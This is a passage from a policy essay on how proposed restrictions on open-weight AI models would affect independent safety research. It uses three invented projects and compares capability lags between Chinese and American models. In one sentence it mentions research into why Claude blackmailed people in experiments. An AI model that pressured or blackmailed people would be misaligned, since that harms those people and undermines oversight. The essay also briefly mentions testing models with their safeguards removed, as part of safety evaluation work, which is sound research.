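| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | China | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4 |
| GLM 5.2 | China | June 2026 | 152.0 | 7 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | United States | June 2026 | 143.1 | 14 |
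| Gemma 4 31B | United States | April 2026 | 142.4 | 15 |

By this measure, a researcher who had to replace Kimi K3 with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra would go from 4 months behind the frontier to 14, the same loss as in the first ten months of a complete stop. However, the loss would not keep growing as long as American developers continued to release better models.

The gap may be smaller, because Inkling-Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 150.2 in July 2026, about nine months behind the frontier. However, Epoch's August list doesn't show which models have public weights. The scores are also uncertain by two or three points in either direction, which can change the lag by several months, but Kimi K3's lead over Nemotron is too large for this uncertainty to explain.

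### Three projects under four rules

Three invented projects help to show which researchers each rule would affect.

- **Data filtering:** a university trains 7-billion-parameter models with and without text on dangerous biology. At the scale of Deep Ignorance, each run takes about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP.
- **Interpretability:** a non-profit group in the United States studies the internal activity of DeepSeek-V3.1.
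- **Evaluation:** a small American institute wants to download a new open model as good as Kimi K3's successor, remove its safeguards and measure how much it would help an attacker.

| Rule | Data filtering | Interpretability | Evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on releases above a capability line | Continues | Continues, but stronger versions may not appear | Needs the developer's permission |
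| Mandatory testing before release | Continues if small models are exempt | Continues, and new versions come later | Starts later, or not at all if the model fails |
| US ban on Chinese models | Continues | Stops if the ban covers running a model | Stops if the model is Chinese and the ban covers downloads |
| Chinese export limits | Continues | Continues, but the next version may need a licence | Depends on the licence |

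The data-filtering project continues in every case because its models are far too small and weak for these rules to cover. Training each model takes less than 1/4,000 of the computation at California's and China's thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP. If a US ban defined derived models very broadly, the team might need to check that no Chinese model had written part of the project's training text.

The effect on the other two projects depends heavily on whether a capability line is fixed or moves with the frontier. If lawmakers fix the line, open models can improve until they reach it, after which their lag behind the frontier grows by a year every year, as it would under a complete stop. If the line moves, for example by allowing any model no better than the best closed model of a year earlier, the lag stays at about a year. Researchers could do most of their current work with that lag, though they would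 still find new kinds of behaviour late.

Mandatory testing would set back independent safety research much less. Z.ai took two weeks for its extra checks on GLM 5.3, and a delay of that length amounts to about half a point on Epoch's index. The evaluation project might benefit, because the institute could compare its results with the official ones. But a strict pass mark would turn the test into a capability line, with the effects just described.

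A US ban on Chinese models could do the most damage to the interpretability project, which would keep its existing copy under every other rule. The group could switch to Nemotron, but it would have to repeat its earlier experiments and might not find the same behaviour in the new model. Groups in Britain or Canada could keep using DeepSeek, but that would not help most of the field if CSET's sample is representative, because 64% of its papers had authors at American organisations. The ban would also directly harm the evaluation project because, according to Webster in July 2026, Chinese laboratories provide practically all up-to-date open language models.

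China's draft rules would affect few current models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the largest Chinese training runs so far used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the limit. Only four recent Chinese models have more than two trillion parameters, and DeepSeek made none of them. But ChinaTalk expects DeepSeek's and Z.ai's next releases to exceed two trillion, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion.

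The rule for top-ten models is harder to predict. A developer could need a licence because its model ranked among the world's top ten for general performance, a specialised skill, number of users, training efficiency or safety. The draft also covers important checkpoints and training code. Chinese developers rarely publish these now, and the controls would give them another reason not to.

The effect depends on whether officials approve open releases as quickly as the commerce ministry has promised. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) quotes an account linked to China's state broadcaster, which said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and received open-source rights within a week of the announcement. Neither company had confirmed this. If it is true, the evaluation project might lose only a few days. But the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export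 Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) noted on 20 November that it was still unsettled which technologies the rules would control and which activities companies must register.

Chinese developers have also started to change their models before release. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Where the weights are public, the institute can test whether further training restores those abilities, which is a useful new question for the evaluation project.

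### Indirect effects

Researchers can lose access to a model even when no law forbids them to use it, most likely at universities with defence funding. The Pentagon's ban still allows a laboratory to use Qwen in separate projects, but a university's lawyers might find it simpler to forbid Chinese models on all its computers than to prove the separation to an auditor. Such policies could have a wide effect, because nearly 90% of the papers in CSET's sample had an author at an academic institution.

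Uncertainty over the Entity List might have a similar effect. The list restricts sales to a company, not downloads of its models, but *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) says that a listing effectively bars Americans from accessing a Chinese laboratory's technology without a licence. If lawyers read the list the same way, a listing could stop research the rule was never meant to cover. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of October, the government had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer in response to allegations of large-scale distillation.

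Webster expects that companies ordered to withdraw a model might remove it from the main hosting sites as a formality, even though other copies stayed online. Researchers could still find it, but they would have to trust a stranger's copy, which someone might have altered. They could detect changes with a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, if somebody had recorded it from the original. Universities and libraries could protect a lot of future research cheaply by storing copies of important models with their checksums.

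Most open models are on one site, Hugging Face, and Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying the company for $12.93 billion. The Next Web reported that Nvidia promised to leave the site open. Nvidia has a good commercial reason to keep that promise, since open models run on its chips. But it also needs US government licences to sell advanced chips abroad, so it may find it harder than an independent company to resist government pressure over Chinese models. It would also control the main site for distributing models that compete with its own Nemotron models. This doesn't show that the purchase will reduce access, but it makes a second public archive more valuable.

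Measures against distillation can also affect research done through an API. Zhou reports that Anthropic restricted users' ability to edit conversation history after finding large-scale attempts to copy Claude. Safety researchers sometimes make such edits, for example to see whether a model will continue with a harmful plan that appears to be its own. If the new limits block these experiments on Claude, researchers will have to run them on open models. Restrictions on closed and open models could therefore each make the other more harmful to safety research.

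### What EleutherAI has asked for

EleutherAI has argued for openness since it began, but it hasn't asked governments to leave open models entirely unregulated. In July 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, EleutherAI joined Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons and others in a policy paper. They asked lawmakers to make clear that developers do not take on the Act's duties merely by publishing open-source components in a public repository. They also asked for a research exemption that allowed limited testing in real conditions, and for requirements on large models that were proportionate to how people develop and use them.

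Three years later, EleutherAI signed the open letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights. The two positions are compatible, because a government can regulate how companies use or sell models without restricting their publication. They would conflict if the government restricted the publication of models above a certain level of capability.

EleutherAI itself stops short of publishing everything. Its researchers and their partners withheld Deep Ignorance's dataset of filtered biology text, and they presented filtering as a way for developers to publish weights more safely. This suggests a possible compromise in which developers release a model after removing the most dangerous knowledge from its training data, although the method has so far worked mainly for biology.

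EleutherAI, which Hugging Face has helped to fund, would be among the first to lose from a broad restriction. Its statements are good evidence of what independent researchers want, but they don't measure how much research a given rule would prevent.

### The case that the loss would be small

People who favour restrictions can accept most of what researchers say about needing weights and still conclude that restrictions are worth the loss to research. One reason is that open research makes AI more capable as well as safer. CSET wrote, before the US government's 2024 review, that open sharing had helped drive much AI research and that open models might accelerate it. Patel and Han's results on newer public corpora support this. Two thirds of CSET's 258 papers fine-tuned a model, often to make it better at some task. Anyone who believes that AI is advancing too fast might welcome a rule that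 slowed this work.

But such a rule could slow independent safety research more than it slowed the leading companies. Those companies have private data, chips and large research teams, so they would carry on without new open releases. CSET also mentions an opposite effect, in which closed developers earn less and have less reason to invest in expensive research when customers choose open models over paid ones. Nobody has shown which effect is larger, so it is hard to know whether restricting open models would slow frontier AI development at all.

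A lot of safety research also takes place inside companies. Anthropic developed the Jacobian lens, tested data filtering on its own models and studied why Claude blackmailed people in experiments, without help from others' open releases. If company researchers produce the most important results, losing outside work might not matter much.

Past outside research makes this argument less convincing. Deep Ignorance tested whether filtering survives fine-tuning, which Anthropic's study had left for later. Nanda found that the evidence for step-by-step reasoning was weaker in Qwen than in Claude. Company and outside research also overlap more than the argument implies. About half of the papers in CSET's sample had an author at a company, and about 35% had authors from both companies and universities. Restrictions on open models would therefore affect some company researchers too, though they could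 often switch to their employer's models.

A third argument is that some safety research exists only because developers publish weights. EleutherAI studies safeguards that survive fine-tuning because anyone can fine-tune an open model. If nobody released capable open models, the world would need fewer such safeguards, and the researchers could work on something else. This argument is correct for future models if releases stopped worldwide, but much weaker for a rule in only the US or China, because developers in other countries could keep releasing models and criminals might steal the weights of closed ones.

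The case for restrictions is strongest for a narrow rule with a research exemption. Suppose a government banned the publication only of models that gave serious help with biological weapons, and let approved researchers study them securely. The data-filtering and interpretability projects would continue as before. The evaluation project would need approval, but few people would want such a model to be available to everyone. The rule would set safety research back only a little, and much less than a complete stop or a general ban on Chinese models would.

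Whether a real exemption would work this well depends on its terms. Researchers would need permission to modify the model, to share modified copies with other approved groups who want to check the results, and to publish without the developer's consent. They would also need a copy of the weights, which the government would have to make the developer supply. If the exemption covered only universities and government institutes, it could exclude non-profits such as EleutherAI. An exemption limited to citizens would exclude many graduate students. If approval took six months, closed models would have gained another 7 points by the time the work began.
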